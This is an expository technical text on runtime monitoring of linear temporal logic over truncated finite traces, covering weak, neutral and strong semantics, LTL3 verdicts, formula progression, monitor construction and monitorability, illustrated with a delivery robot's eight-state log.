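| Formula at state i | Weak view | Neutral view | Strong view |
|---|---|---|---|
| F φ | always true, because φ holds weakly past the end | φ holds at some recorded k ≥ i | φ holds strongly at some recorded k ≥ i |
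| G φ | φ holds weakly at every recorded k ≥ i | φ holds at every recorded k ≥ i | always false, because φ fails strongly past the end |
| not φ | φ does not hold strongly at i | φ does not hold at i | φ does not hold weakly at i |

The bottom row has to switch between the weak and strong views. On the robot's log, F goal is in doubt because the robot hasn't arrived but still may. Its negation, "not F goal", is in doubt for the same reason, so both should pass under the weak view. To score "not F goal" weakly, the monitor has to check whether F goal holds *strongly*. It doesn't, so "not F goal" passes. A formula and its negation can therefore both pass weakly, and both fail strongly. Code that negates a verdict without switching views has a bug, because it would turn the weak pass on F goal into a failure of "not F goal" without any evidence against it.

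Eisner and Fisman later gave an equivalent definition in *Temporal Logic Made Practical*, their chapter on industrial specification languages. It resembles the padding with an "end" symbol, except that the weak view pads the log forever with a symbol that satisfies every Boolean expression, even "false", and the strong view pads it with one that satisfies none, not even "true". Negating a formula swaps the two symbols.

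On any log with at least one state, a formula that holds strongly also holds neutrally, and one that holds neutrally also holds weakly. Eisner and colleagues prove this by induction on the structure of the formula. Atomic propositions have the same value in all three views, and "and" preserves both implications. If "not φ" holds strongly, then φ doesn't hold weakly. So φ doesn't hold neutrally either, since otherwise it would hold weakly, and therefore "not φ" holds neutrally. The same argument takes "not φ" from neutral to weak. If φ U ψ holds strongly, then ψ holds strongly at some position k, which must be a recorded state because nothing holds strongly past the end. The same k satisfies both the neutral and weak clauses. "Next" works the same way.

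A second theorem in the paper shows that if a log passes a formula weakly, so does every shorter log from the same start, and if it passes strongly, so does every extension. Weak failures and strong passes are therefore permanent. All three views agree with ordinary LTL on infinite traces, so these two verdicts are also conclusive. A neutral verdict can flip at any state. For example, F goal fails neutrally until the robot reaches the goal, and the verdict on F G safe flips whenever "safe" does.

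The weak view misses some violations that are already certain. No run can satisfy both F G dock and F G not dock, since the robot can't end up at the dock for good and also away from it for good. Their conjunction still passes weakly on every log, because each half begins with F and the weak view passes any formula that does. Eisner and colleagues connect this to the existing notion of an informative prefix, roughly a log that contains enough to explain why the formula fails. A formula fails weakly exactly on its informative prefixes. The three-valued reading LTL3 catches contradictions of this kind.

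### The robot's log under all three views

| Formula | Weak | Neutral | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| G safe | pass | pass | fail |
| F goal | pass | fail | fail |
| G (low battery implies F dock) | pass | fail | fail |
| G F goal | pass | fail | fail |
| F G safe | pass | pass | fail |

Every formula passes under the weak semantics and fails under the strong semantics, so the eight states are not enough to decide any of them. Only the neutral column distinguishes between the formulas, but its verdicts are based on the false assumption that the run ended at state 7, where it was cut off.

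A different log could have changed some of the entries. One state with a clearance of 0.2 metres would make G safe fail in all three views, and one visit to the delivery point would make F goal pass in all three. No log can change the weak or strong entries for the other three formulas, because each contains an "eventually" that is always true in the weak view and an "always" that is never true in the strong view.

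The choice of view therefore depends on both the formula and the purpose of the verdict. A regression test, for example, reruns stored scenarios after each change to the policy. Eisner and Fisman distinguish between tests that run until they can confirm the correct output and tests that may stop at any time. If the test is meant to run until the robot delivers its parcel, the neutral view is right, and an episode without a delivery fails. If the test stops after eight seconds because the computer is needed for something else, the neutral view fails the policy because the test was short. The weak view suits this case better because it reports only violations that the log contains.

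In both cases the formula stays the same. Eisner and colleagues insist on this because a requirement should describe the system, not the tool that checks it. Without the views, an engineer would have to replace "until" with its weak version for short simulations and change it back for other checks.

An incident alarm should also use the weak view, so that it goes off only when the violation is certain. For G safe, that is the first state with a clearance below 0.3 metres. The strong view would raise the alarm at state 0 of every run, and the neutral view would raise an alarm for F goal at every state before arrival. The paper associates the weak view with a preference for false positives, where a "positive" is a verdict that the formula holds. For an alarm, a false positive in this sense is a missed incident. The weak view misses every "eventually" that never comes true. For example, if a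 robot's battery goes flat in a stairwell, the alarm for G (low battery implies F dock) never goes off. The requirement needs a deadline for the alarm to catch this failure.

The weak view is dangerous in a release gate, the check that decides whether a new version of the policy may go into service, because a robot that never moves from a safe starting point weakly passes all five formulas. The gate should require a strong pass for F goal, so that the delivery is in the log. No finite log can strongly pass G safe, so the gate has to accept a weak pass for that formula and record it as "no violation in eight seconds". The neutral view gives the same verdicts on these two formulas. It is also a sensible choice for G (low battery implies F dock), because it fails any log that ends with a warning unanswered, and the remedy is to run a longer episode. It is unsuitable for G F goal and F G safe,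 where its verdict depends only on the last state.

### Resets

A chip's reset signal cancels whatever the chip was doing, including requests it has not yet answered. Aborting a robot's job and restarting its controller is equivalent. Eisner and colleagues treat a reset as a truncation that calls for the weak view, and they add a logical operator for it, trunc_w. The formula "φ trunc_w reset" holds if φ holds on the whole log, or if a reset occurs at some state k and the states before k satisfy φ under the weak view.

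Suppose the battery runs low at state 5, the operator resets the robot at state 6, and the robot never docks. The formula G (low battery implies F dock) fails on the whole log under the neutral semantics, but it passes with "trunc_w reset" because the reset cancelled the obligation to dock. Faults before the reset still count, so if the robot was unsafe at state 3, G safe fails with or without "trunc_w reset".

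Using "weak until" to require each state to be in order until the reset can give a different result from trunc_w. Eisner and Fisman show this with an example that fits the robot. Suppose the robot must be at its dock exactly three states after a warning, and again the warning comes at state 5 and the reset at state 6. The formula (low battery implies X X X dock) W reset fails because the part in brackets has to hold at state 5, and it refers to state 8, after the reset. The formula G (low battery implies X X X dock) trunc_w reset passes because the part before trunc_w is evaluated on a log that stops at state 5.

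With this operator, the whole formula is true if the states before the first reset pass weakly, whatever the robot does later. A monitor should therefore start a new trace once the controller is running again.

A stricter rule accepts the part before a reset only if some continuation could have satisfied the formula. An early version of Sugar, a specification language for hardware, used this rule. It makes model checking require far more computation, and the amount rises steeply as resets are nested more deeply. With the weak rule, model checking stays in the same complexity class as for ordinary LTL.

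The strong counterpart, trunc_s, is useful when human takeovers count against the policy. "φ trunc_s takeover" holds if φ holds on the log and the states before each takeover already pass φ strongly. For F goal, the robot must reach its goal before anyone intervenes. For G safe, nobody may intervene at all, because no finite stretch passes G safe strongly.

### Did the run end, or only the recording?

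The neutral view and LTLf give the same verdicts, and researchers disagree about whether a monitor should ever use them. Amjad and colleagues, who keep the infinite reading, object that such verdicts can depend on when the recording happens to stop. In their example, a light flashes on and off forever, and its log satisfies G F on if it stops while the light is on but not if it stops one state later. The work on LTLf starts from plans and business processes, which do end with a last action or task. Both cases occur in reinforcement learning, where the Farama Foundation distinguishes episodic tasks, which must end, from continuing tasks, which have no end.

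In a one-delivery task, the robot carries a single parcel and then switches itself off. If it switches off without delivering the parcel, F goal is false under LTLf, which matches the customer's judgment. Under the infinite reading, the log alone does not determine whether F goal is true. If we also assume that the robot stays off, for example by repeating the last state forever, F goal is false there too.

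If the robot does deliver the parcel, both readings make F goal true on arrival, but they differ on G safe. LTLf makes it true at the end of the job, while on the infinite reading it stays open forever. An engineer who wants to keep the infinite reading can write the end of the job into the formula, as safe U (safe and goal), which becomes conclusively true when the robot arrives safely. But every requirement then has to include the ending or rely on an assumption about what follows, so LTLf is simpler here and has no drawback.

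The objection has force for robots in continuous service. Suppose a robot works around the clock and its recorder starts a new file every hour. The robot gets one low-battery warning an hour and always reaches its dock two minutes later. If the files start at arbitrary moments, about one in thirty ends between a warning and the docking, and LTLf reports a violation of G (low battery implies F dock) in each of those files, even though the robot did nothing wrong. LTLf reports violations of G F dock even more often, for the same reason as with the formula for the flashing light. For this robot, the LTLf verdicts depend on where the recorder cut the log, and the infinite reading is the right one, although it will never give a conclusive verdict on either formula.

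Allowing both finite and infinite runs doesn't avoid the choice. Amjad and colleagues point out that a monitor can then no longer assume another state will follow. They cite a proof that, under this reading, the only properties guaranteed a conclusive verdict on every run are the trivial ones, which either all runs satisfy or none do.

Eisner and Fisman define a finite path as maximal if its last state has no successor in the model of the system, which gives a usable test of whether a log is complete. The result depends on what the model includes, and that can differ between requirements. Suppose the delivery robot hands over its parcel and parks in a hospital corridor. Its log is complete for "deliver the parcel on this job", but for G safe it is truncated if the requirement covers parked robots, because someone can still push a trolley up against the robot.

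## Computing a three-valued verdict state by state

On the delivery robot's truncated log, all five formulas pass under the weak view and fail under the strong view. A monitor can report this disagreement directly if it has a third verdict, "inconclusive". LTL3 adds this verdict to LTL. Formulas keep their meaning on infinite traces, and the third verdict applies to finite traces that don't determine whether the formula holds.

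### What the three verdicts mean

Let u be the trace recorded so far. A formula φ has one of three verdicts on u:

- **True**, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ.
- **False**, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ.
- **Inconclusive** otherwise, which means that some continuations satisfy φ and others violate it.

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi had already named the traces that give a conclusive verdict. A good prefix of φ is a trace on which φ is true in this sense, and a bad prefix is one on which it is false.

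G safe and F goal are both inconclusive after the robot's eight states. They are also inconclusive on an empty log, so a recording that crashes before logging any states doesn't count as a pass in the safety statistics.

Earlier monitors gave only two verdicts, often by using the weak or the strong view. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2006), in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, argue that each of these views misleads on some formulas. If p has not yet occurred, calling "never p" true is misleading, because the next state may violate it. But "no p until initialisation" becomes permanently true if initialisation happens before any p. A tester needs to know whether a "true" verdict is permanent or could still be overturned.

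The robot's formula safe U goal has the same form as "no p until initialisation". Its verdicts depend on how far the robot has got:

| Robot so far | Weak | Neutral | Strong | LTL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, still on its way | pass | fail | fail | inconclusive |
| At the goal, safe until then | pass | pass | pass | true |
| Unsafe before reaching the goal | fail | fail | fail | false |

With only two verdicts, two of the three situations must get the same one. A robot still on its way gets the same verdict as one that has arrived under the weak view, and the same verdict as one that has already broken the rule under the other two views.

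An engineer could evaluate a formula under both the weak and strong views and treat it as inconclusive if it passes the weak view but fails the strong one. For most formulas this gives the LTL3 verdict. But this method would report the contradiction "F G dock and F G not dock" as inconclusive on every log, although its LTL3 verdict is false before the robot starts.

### Why a conclusive verdict is final and cannot come earlier

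Suppose the verdict for φ on u is true, and the robot then passes through more states v. Every infinite continuation of the trace uv is also a continuation of u, so it satisfies φ, and the verdict on uv is still true. The same argument works for false, so the monitor can stop once it reaches either verdict.

No reliable monitor can reach the verdict sooner, either. If φ is inconclusive on u, at least one continuation of u satisfies φ and at least one violates it, so a monitor that reported "true" or "false" on u would be wrong about one of them.

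Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2023), in *General Anticipatory Monitoring for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, call this property anticipation, meaning that the monitor reports a verdict as soon as it is inevitable. Their example is X X false, which no trace can satisfy. A naive monitor takes two steps to reach the "false", whereas an anticipatory one reports the false verdict immediately. An anticipatory monitor also gives equivalent formulas the same verdicts at the same times, so an engineer can rewrite a requirement for readability without changing when its alarm goes off.

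"Inevitable" here refers to the labels alone, and the definition considers every sequence of labels, including physically impossible ones. If the robot is 0.4 metres from a wall and moving too fast to brake, a collision is certain, but G safe remains inconclusive until the log contains a state with less than 0.3 metres of clearance. Kallwies and colleagues extend their algorithm for finite-trace logics to use assumptions about the system. With the assumption that a robot with a flat battery never moves again, for example, F goal would become false as soon as the battery went flat away from the goal.

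A conclusive verdict is final only if the monitor always evaluates the formula from the same starting state. Kallwies and colleagues call this initial monitoring and contrast it with recurrent monitoring, which checks at every state whether the formula holds from that state onwards. If the robot is unsafe at state 4 and safe again at state 5, the initial verdict on G safe becomes false at state 4 and stays false. The recurrent verdict at state 5 is inconclusive, since the run from state 5 has been safe so far. Anyone interpreting a tool's output therefore needs to know which kind of monitoring it uses.

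### Rewriting the formula after each state

The definition of LTL3 refers to infinitely many continuations, so a monitor can't apply it directly. Formula progression computes the verdict one state at a time. The monitor stores a formula and, after each state, replaces it with the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. Froduald Kabanza and colleagues introduced the technique for planning programs, and others later used it for testing and monitoring.

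Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, set out the rules. With φ' for what remains of φ after the current state, they are:

- "True" remains "true".
- An atomic proposition p becomes "true" if p is in the state's label and "false" if it isn't.
- "Not φ" becomes "not φ'", and "φ and ψ" becomes "φ' and ψ'".
- X φ becomes φ, because the next state is now the one to check.
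- φ U ψ becomes ψ' or (φ' and (φ U ψ)).

The rules for F and G follow from their definitions. F φ is true U φ, so it becomes φ' or (true and F φ), which simplifies to:

`F φ  becomes  φ' or F φ`

G φ is "not F not φ". This becomes "not (not φ' or F not φ)", which simplifies to:

`G φ  becomes  φ' and G φ`

"Eventually φ" means that the current state satisfies φ or "eventually φ" holds from the next state. "Always φ" means that the current state satisfies φ and "always φ" holds from the next state. On completed traces, a monitor used much the same equivalences backwards from the last state. Here it uses them forwards, and it needs no weak "next" because LTL3 assumes that another state will always follow.

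At state 0 of the robot's log, "safe" is true and "goal" is false. The three formulas progress as follows:

- G safe becomes "true and G safe", which is G safe.
- F goal becomes "false or F goal", which is F goal.
- Safe U goal becomes "false or (true and (safe U goal))", which is safe U goal.

States 1 to 7 have the same values for "safe" and "goal", so each state leaves the monitor's three original formulas unchanged. After state 7, all three verdicts are inconclusive.

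The battery requirement G (low battery implies F dock), or R for short, does change. At a state without a low-battery warning, the part in brackets is true, so R stays the same. At state 5 the battery is low and the robot isn't at its dock, so R becomes "F dock and R". The formula stays the same at states 6 and 7. If the robot reached its dock at state 8, "F dock" would become "true" and only R would remain. The stored formula therefore shows what the robot still has to do, which is useful in a report to an operator.

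Now suppose the clearance at state 4 had been 0.2 metres instead of 0.4, with everything else unchanged. "Safe" is then false at state 4:

| After state | G safe | F goal | safe U goal | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | G safe | F goal | safe U goal | R |
| 4 | **false** | F goal | **false** | R |
| 5 to 7 | false | F goal | false | F dock and R |

G safe becomes "false and G safe", which is false. Safe U goal becomes "false or (false and (safe U goal))", which is also false. Both verdicts stay false through the safe states 5 to 7, because "false" progresses to "false". F goal stays open because the robot can still reach its goal after coming too close to an obstacle.

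The monitor never rereads the log, but its stored formula can grow. For example, G (low battery implies X X X dock) requires the robot to be at its dock exactly three states after each state where the battery is low. If the battery is low at states 5, 6 and 7, the monitor must store "dock and X dock and X X dock" alongside the original formula, for the visits due at states 8, 9 and 10. Repeated progression can make formulas grow exponentially. According to Amjad and colleagues, two groups that used the technique found that simplifying after every state kept the formulas manageable in most practical cases, while Grigore Roşu and Klaus Havelund warn that pathological cases remain.

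### The verdicts of the parts are not enough

If each part of a formula has its own monitor, a truth table can combine some of their verdicts. For example, "true or anything" is true, and "false and anything" is false. But two inconclusive verdicts are not enough to determine the verdict for the whole formula.

A truth table can't always give the right verdict on a disjunction from the verdicts on its two halves, as Amjad and colleagues show with "F a or F not a". Before the first state, both halves are inconclusive, but the disjunction is already true because the first state will either satisfy a or not. The halves of "F b or F not c" are also inconclusive before the first state, but so is the disjunction, since b might never hold while c always does. A truth table has only one entry for "inconclusive or inconclusive", and that entry can't be right for both formulas.

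In the first example, a truth table would miss the verdict in only one state, since one half becomes true as soon as the robot's first label arrives. For "F G dock and F G not dock", it would never reach the correct verdict, "false", because each half stays inconclusive on every finite trace. Separate monitors for separate requirements are still sound, because a "false" from any one of them refutes the whole list. They can overlook a conflict between requirements, so it is worth checking once, before deployment, that some run can satisfy the whole list.

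Bauer and colleagues defined LTL3 only through its relation to ordinary LTL, and claimed elsewhere that nobody could define it by building up from the parts of a formula. Amjad and colleagues show that this holds only if the parts contribute truth values. They instead assign each formula two sets of traces. The "true" set contains the formula's good prefixes and the infinite traces that satisfy it. The "false" set contains its bad prefixes and the infinite traces that violate it. A finite trace in neither set gets the verdict "inconclusive".

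The "true" and "false" sets of a compound formula can be built from those of its parts. "Not" swaps the "true" and "false" sets. "And" keeps the traces that are in both "true" sets. "Or" merges the two "true" sets, then adds every finite trace whose infinite continuations all lie in the combined set. The "false" sets follow the same rules with "and" and "or" exchanged.

For "F a or F not a", the "true" set of F a contains the traces with at least one state where a holds, and the "true" set of F not a contains those with at least one state where a fails. Their union contains every trace except the empty one. It therefore contains every infinite continuation of the empty trace, so the last step adds the empty trace, and the verdict is true before the monitor reads any state. For "F b or F not c", the infinite trace on which b never holds and c always holds is in neither set, so the last step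 does not add the empty trace, and the initial verdict is inconclusive.

Removing the finite traces from these sets leaves exactly the ordinary meaning of the formula in LTL. Amjad and colleagues conclude that LTL3 is another presentation of LTL, and that "inconclusive" is the absence of a truth value rather than a third one. They checked the theory with the proof checker Isabelle and published the formal proofs as *Definitive Set Semantics for LTL3* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024).

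Since the sets are usually infinite, no monitor can store them. Their use is as a standard against which to prove an algorithm correct.

### How weak simplification delays a verdict

By this standard, formula progression is correct provided the monitor recognises every progressed formula that is equivalent to "true" or "false", even when it isn't written that way. Amjad and colleagues prove that a trace is a good prefix of φ exactly when the progressed formula is true of every trace, and a bad prefix exactly when that formula is true of none.

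When the robot reaches its goal, for example, the rule for "until" turns F goal into "true or (true and F goal)". A program that only compares the stored formula with the constant "true" will not detect that the goal has been reached. Ordinary propositional simplification fixes this case but isn't enough for every formula. It treats the two halves of "X a or X not a" as unrelated, so it cannot reduce the formula to "true" until one more state has turned it into "a or not a".

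Suppose the delivery robot must be at the dock two states after a low-battery warning and away from the dock two states after a message that the dock is blocked. In symbols, these rules are G (low battery implies X X dock) and G (blocked implies X X not dock). If both signals arrive at state 5, no continuation can satisfy both rules, so the LTL3 verdict on their conjunction is false at once. Progression leaves "X dock and X not dock" together with the two rules. A simplifier that works only propositionally doesn't find the contradiction until state 6, when "dock and not dock" appears, so an operator who relies on this monitor learns of it one second late.

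For "F G dock and F G not dock", the delay is infinite. Depending on the latest state, progression produces combinations of "G dock", "F G dock", "G not dock" and "F G not dock". None of these four is the direct negation of another, so propositional rules never reduce the formula to "false".

A complete simplifier has to recognise every formula that is always true or always false. Amjad and colleagues mention a simple but slow method that translates the stored formula and its negation into Büchi automata after every state and tests whether each accepts anything. The alternative is to do this work once, before the robot starts.

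### Building the monitor in advance

Bauer and colleagues translate a formula into a finite-state machine that has a verdict attached to each of its states. During the run, the monitor only has to look up where the latest label leads. The construction has five steps:

1. Translate φ and "not φ" into two Büchi automata. Negating the formula avoids the much harder job of complementing an automaton.
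2. For every state of both automata, test whether the automaton accepts at least one infinite trace from there. The test takes time proportional to the size of the automaton.
3. Treat both as ordinary automata on finite traces, in which the accepting states are those that passed the test.
4. Make both deterministic, so that each label leads to exactly one next state.
5. Run the two side by side as a single machine, called their product, and merge states that can never lead to different verdicts.

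After step 3, the automaton for φ accepts a finite trace exactly when some continuation satisfies φ. If it rejects the trace, the verdict is false. The automaton for "not φ" accepts exactly when some continuation violates φ, so if it rejects, the verdict is true. If both accept, the verdict is inconclusive.

The emptiness test in step 2 allows the monitor to give early verdicts. Without it, an automaton could keep running for a long time through states from which it can no longer accept anything. For "F G dock and F G not dock", no state of the automaton passes the test, so the monitor starts with the verdict "false". The test also avoids the planning papers' mistake of relying on the Büchi automaton's original accepting states.

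For safe U goal, the automaton for the formula needs two states, "waiting" and "arrived". It can stay in "waiting" while the robot is safe and move to "arrived" when the robot is at its goal. It then stays in "arrived" whatever follows. The automaton for the negation has the states "pending" and "broken". It can stay in "pending" while the robot isn't at its goal and move to "broken" if the robot is neither safe nor at its goal. All four states pass the emptiness test.

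Neither automaton is deterministic. If the robot is both safe and at its goal, for example, "waiting" allows two moves. Step 4 solves this by keeping track of all the states that an automaton could be in. From the start, one label leads to the following sets:

| Label | Automaton for the formula | Automaton for the negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | waiting | pending | inconclusive |
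| safe, not at goal | waiting | pending | inconclusive |
| safe, at goal | waiting or arrived | no state left | true |
| unsafe, at goal | arrived | no state left | true |
| unsafe, not at goal | no state left | pending or broken | false |

A fifth combination can occur later, when a robot that has already broken the rule reaches its goal. Two of the five always give "true" and two always give "false", so merging those with the same verdict leaves three states, one for each verdict. On the robot's original log, this machine stays in its inconclusive state for all eight steps. In the variant with 0.2 metres of clearance, it moves to "false" at state 4 of the log and stays there.

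Bauer and colleagues work through a formula of the same form, "not spawn U init". It guards against a known problem in C++, where a program can start threads before initialising the objects they need. As drawn, both of their automata allow two moves on some labels, so step 4 is necessary there too, although they describe the automata as already deterministic.

The `ltl2mon` script in *LTL3 Tools* (Bauer, 2018), a free collection of programs, builds these monitors automatically. It takes an LTL formula and prints the monitor as a diagram, colouring bad states red, good states green and inconclusive states yellow.

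### How large the monitors get

Translating a formula into Büchi automata can increase its size exponentially, and making the automata deterministic can add a second exponential increase. For a formula of size n, the monitor can therefore have on the order of 2^(2^n) states, a function that exceeds four billion at n = 5. Merging states gives the smallest possible deterministic monitor, but Bauer and colleagues cite a proof by Kupferman and Vardi that some formulas need a double-exponential number of states even then.

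One reason a monitor grows is that it has to track which goals have been met. For a delivery round, "F goal1 and F goal2 and ... and F goal10" requires the robot to visit ten places in any order. A single deterministic monitor needs 2^10 = 1,024 states to track which of the ten the robot has already visited. Ten separate monitors need two states each, and combining their verdicts is safe here because the ten visits don't conflict.

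To find out how often size is a problem in practice, Bauer and colleagues used the specifications from which Matthew Dwyer and colleagues had derived common patterns, such as "P always follows Q" and "P holds between Q and R". Of the 447 specifications, 108 were labeled LTL, and 97 of those were usable. The other 11 were incomplete or belonged to a different logic.

For 43 of the 97 formulas, the monitor consisted of a single inconclusive state, so no finite trace can decide them. The other 54 had monitors with about as many states as the formula had symbols and operators. Each of these monitors was smaller than the two Büchi automata it was built from combined, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

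The double-exponential bound is therefore a poor predictor of monitor size for typical requirements of this kind. However, the evidence comes from software specifications, and Bauer and colleagues attribute the small sizes to the formulas in the collection, not to their method. A robot's monitor can also become large because every state needs a transition for every possible label, and ten propositions give 1,024 labels.

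If the deterministic machine is too large, the monitor can skip step 4 and keep the sets of possible states in memory during the run, as in the table for safe U goal. This avoids the second exponential increase but requires more work per state. The implementation by Bauer and colleagues does this, but it still builds the automata and runs the emptiness test beforehand.

### Violations that a syntactic monitor misses

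Many monitors break the formula into its syntactic parts and check these against the states, without ever running an emptiness test. Kupferman and Vardi's notion of an informative prefix describes which violations such a monitor can find. An informative prefix, they write, has to "tell the whole story" of why the formula fails.

The story is a list of the parts of the negated formula that have to hold at each state, and nothing may be left over after the last state. For example, the negation of G safe is F not safe. In a log with two states, the first safe and the second unsafe, the list for state 0 contains "F not safe". This isn't fulfilled at state 0, so it carries over to state 1. The list for state 1 contains "F not safe" and "not safe", and both are fulfilled there. Nothing is left over, so the log is informative.

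Bauer and colleagues compare three formulas that are equivalent on infinite traces, since neither X false nor F false can ever hold:

| Formula | Negation | Is the two-state log informative? |
|---|---|---|
| G safe | F not safe | yes |
| G (safe or X false) | F (not safe and X true) | after one more state |
| G (safe or F false) | F (not safe and G true) | never |

For G (safe or X false), the unsafe state leaves "true" to check at the next state. Any next state satisfies it, so the violation becomes informative one state late. For G (safe or F false), the unsafe state leaves "G true", which must be checked again at every later state, so no finite log can complete the list even though the robot has been unsafe. The LTL3 verdict is false at the unsafe state for all three formulas, because it depends only on which infinite traces satisfy them.

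Kupferman and Vardi classify safety formulas by this behaviour. G safe is intentionally safe because all its bad prefixes are informative. G (safe or X false) is accidentally safe because every violating run has an informative prefix, but the earliest bad prefix is not always informative. G (safe or F false) is pathologically safe because some violating runs have no informative prefix.

A template could produce G (safe or F false), though nobody would write it on purpose. Suppose a company's standard requirement is G (safe or F acknowledged), which allows an unsafe state if an operator later acknowledges it. For a robot without an acknowledgement button, someone replaces "acknowledged" with "false". At the first unsafe state, progression with purely propositional simplification turns the formula into "F false and G (safe or F false)", and never reduces it to "false". Under the weak view,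 a formula fails exactly on its informative prefixes, so an alarm based on that view would not go off either. Adding a simplification rule that replaces "F false" with "false" would fix this example, but not every formula of its kind.

A tool could instead accept only intentionally safe formulas. Bauer and colleagues note that Kupferman and Vardi give a procedure to test for this but none to convert other formulas, so the user would have to rewrite those by hand. Bauer and colleagues prefer monitors that report every bad prefix, because these raise the alarm as early as possible, but they concede that checking only for informative prefixes is enough in many applications and may be the most efficient choice. Reports of informative prefixes are also easier to explain, since each prefix comes with a list of reasons, while a bad prefix without such a list can leave the engineer unsure what the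 robot did wrong.

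## Checking whether a property can ever be decided

A monitor that has reported "inconclusive" for an hour may reach a verdict at the next state, or it may be checking a formula that no log can decide. An engineer can tell from the formula alone, before the robot starts, whether any log could decide it.

### Why one state refutes "always" and none confirms it

If p is false at some state of a finite trace u, the verdict on G p is false, because every continuation of u contains that state. If p is true at every state of u, the verdict is inconclusive however long u is, because p could stay true forever, which satisfies G p, or fail at the next state, which violates it. A log of eight safe hours, or 28,800 states, therefore gets the same verdict on G safe as the delivery robot's eight seconds.

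The situation is reversed for F p. If p is true at some state of u, every continuation satisfies F p, so the verdict is true. If p hasn't occurred yet, it may or may not occur later, so the verdict is inconclusive and no finite trace can refute F p.

These arguments work only if p can still become false (for G p) or true (for F p). Both conditions hold for any atomic proposition because LTL3 allows even physically impossible sequences of labels.

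### Safety, guarantee and liveness

Good and bad prefixes, the finite traces on which a formula is already true or already false, give exact definitions of three kinds of property:

- A **safety property** is one where every infinite trace that violates it has a bad prefix. G safe is an example.
- A **guarantee property**, also called co-safety, is one where every infinite trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. F goal is an example.
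- A **liveness property** has no bad prefixes at all, so every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. G F dock is an example.

The negation of a safety property is a guarantee property, and vice versa. Amjad and colleagues call the negation of a liveness property a morbidity property. A morbidity property has no good prefixes, so any finite trace can be extended to one that violates it. G safe is both a safety and a morbidity property.

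The word "liveness" is confusing because it overlaps with "guarantee". As *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) points out, a formula like F goal meets both definitions. It is a liveness property because no log can refute it, and a guarantee because a single state can confirm it. A liveness property is impossible to monitor only if it has no good prefixes either. Leslie Lamport originally described liveness informally as something good eventually happening, and Amjad and colleagues note that the guarantee definition is another way to make this precise. Some authors use "liveness" in that sense.

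Many requirements are neither purely safety nor purely liveness, but Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any set P of infinite traces, the safety property is the set S of infinite traces that have no bad prefix of P, and the liveness property is the set L of infinite traces that are in P or have a bad prefix of P.

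- **P is the intersection of S and L.** A trace in P has no bad prefix, so it is in both sets. A trace in both sets has no bad prefix, so it can only be in L because it is in P.
- **S is a safety property.** A trace outside S has a bad prefix of P. Every other continuation of that prefix is outside S too, so the prefix is also bad for S.
- **L is a liveness property.** Take any finite trace u. If u is a bad prefix of P, all its continuations are in L. If it isn't, at least one continuation is in P and therefore in L.

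Amjad and colleagues prove that every property is the union of a guarantee property and a morbidity property. They then take complements to obtain the theorem that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The formula safe U goal, for example, is the intersection of "safe until goal, or safe forever" and F goal. A monitor can refute only the safety part, since a property and its safety part have the same bad prefixes. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) builds on this idea. It replaces a property that a monitor can't handle with its safety completion, the smallest safety property that contains it, and so keeps every negative verdict. A matching approximation from below keeps the positive verdicts. How much this helps depends on the formula. The safety completion of "G safe and F goal" is G safe, which is worth monitoring, but that of G (low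 battery implies F dock) is "true", which leaves nothing to monitor.

### The verdicts that seven common formulas can receive

In *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*, Gorostiaga and Sánchez describe a finer classification by Havelund and Peled. It sorts properties by whether a finite trace is always, sometimes or never enough to reveal a violation, and does the same for satisfaction. The table applies it to seven formulas, assuming that p, q, r and a can be true or false in any combination. Here r stands for a request and a for its answer.

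| Formula | Verdict "false" | Verdict "true" | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | on every violating run | never | One state without p refutes it, and p can always fail later. |
| F p | never | on every satisfying run | One state with p confirms it, and until then p can still occur. |
| p U q | on some violating runs | on every satisfying run | A state with neither p nor q refutes it and a timely q confirms it, but endless p without q has no bad prefix. |
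| G p and F q | on some violating runs | never | A state without p refutes it, a missing q can still arrive, and p can always fail later. |
| G (r implies F a) | never | never | Any open request can still get its answer, and a later one can always go unanswered. |
| G F p | never | never | p can still recur forever, or never occur again. |
| F G p | never | never | A permanent stretch of p can still begin, and any stretch so far can still end. |

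The request-and-answer formula, G (r implies F a), deserves a full proof because requirements so often take this form. Let u be any finite trace, and consider two ways in which it could continue:

- **Every later state contains a.** Then an answer lies ahead of every position in the trace, including all those in u. F a holds everywhere, so the formula is satisfied.
- **The next state contains r, and neither it nor any later state contains a.** That request never gets an answer, so the formula is violated.

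Since u has one continuation that satisfies the property and another that violates it, the verdict on u is inconclusive. The proof assumes nothing about u, so it applies to every finite log, whether empty or ten years long. A robot that has docked after each of a thousand warnings gets the same verdict on G (low battery implies F dock) as a robot that has never docked after a warning. If the property included a deadline for docking, the monitor could report a violation once a robot missed it.

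The same two continuations prove the last two rows of the table. G F p and F G p both hold if p is true in every later state, and both fail if p is never true again.

### Two ways to require a safe arrival

No log can confirm that a delivery robot is "always safe and eventually at the goal." The monitor reports "inconclusive" even for a flawless delivery, because the robot could still violate G safe later. Safe U goal requires safety only until the robot reaches the goal, so a flawless delivery satisfies it on arrival.

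| Run so far | G safe and F goal | safe U goal |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, not yet at the goal | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Unsafe before reaching the goal | false | false |
| At the goal, safe throughout | inconclusive | true |
| Safe until the goal, unsafe afterwards | false | true |

An engineer who chooses the property in the last row gives up checking for collisions after delivery. If a robot delivers its parcel at state 9 and scrapes a doorpost at state 12, the verdict stays "true". That is acceptable if the job ends at the delivery point, but not if the robot has to drive back through a crowded corridor.

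A monitor can also cover the time after delivery by checking safe U (safe and goal), which requires safety on arrival as well, and separately checking G safe until the recording ends. It then reports a successful episode as "delivered safely, no violation recorded since". Neither check detects a robot that wanders safely and never arrives.

### What different authors mean by "monitorable"

According to Gorostiaga and Sánchez, Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks defined a property as monitorable after the monitor has observed a finite trace u if some finite extension of u gives a conclusive verdict. Whether a property is monitorable can therefore change during a run.

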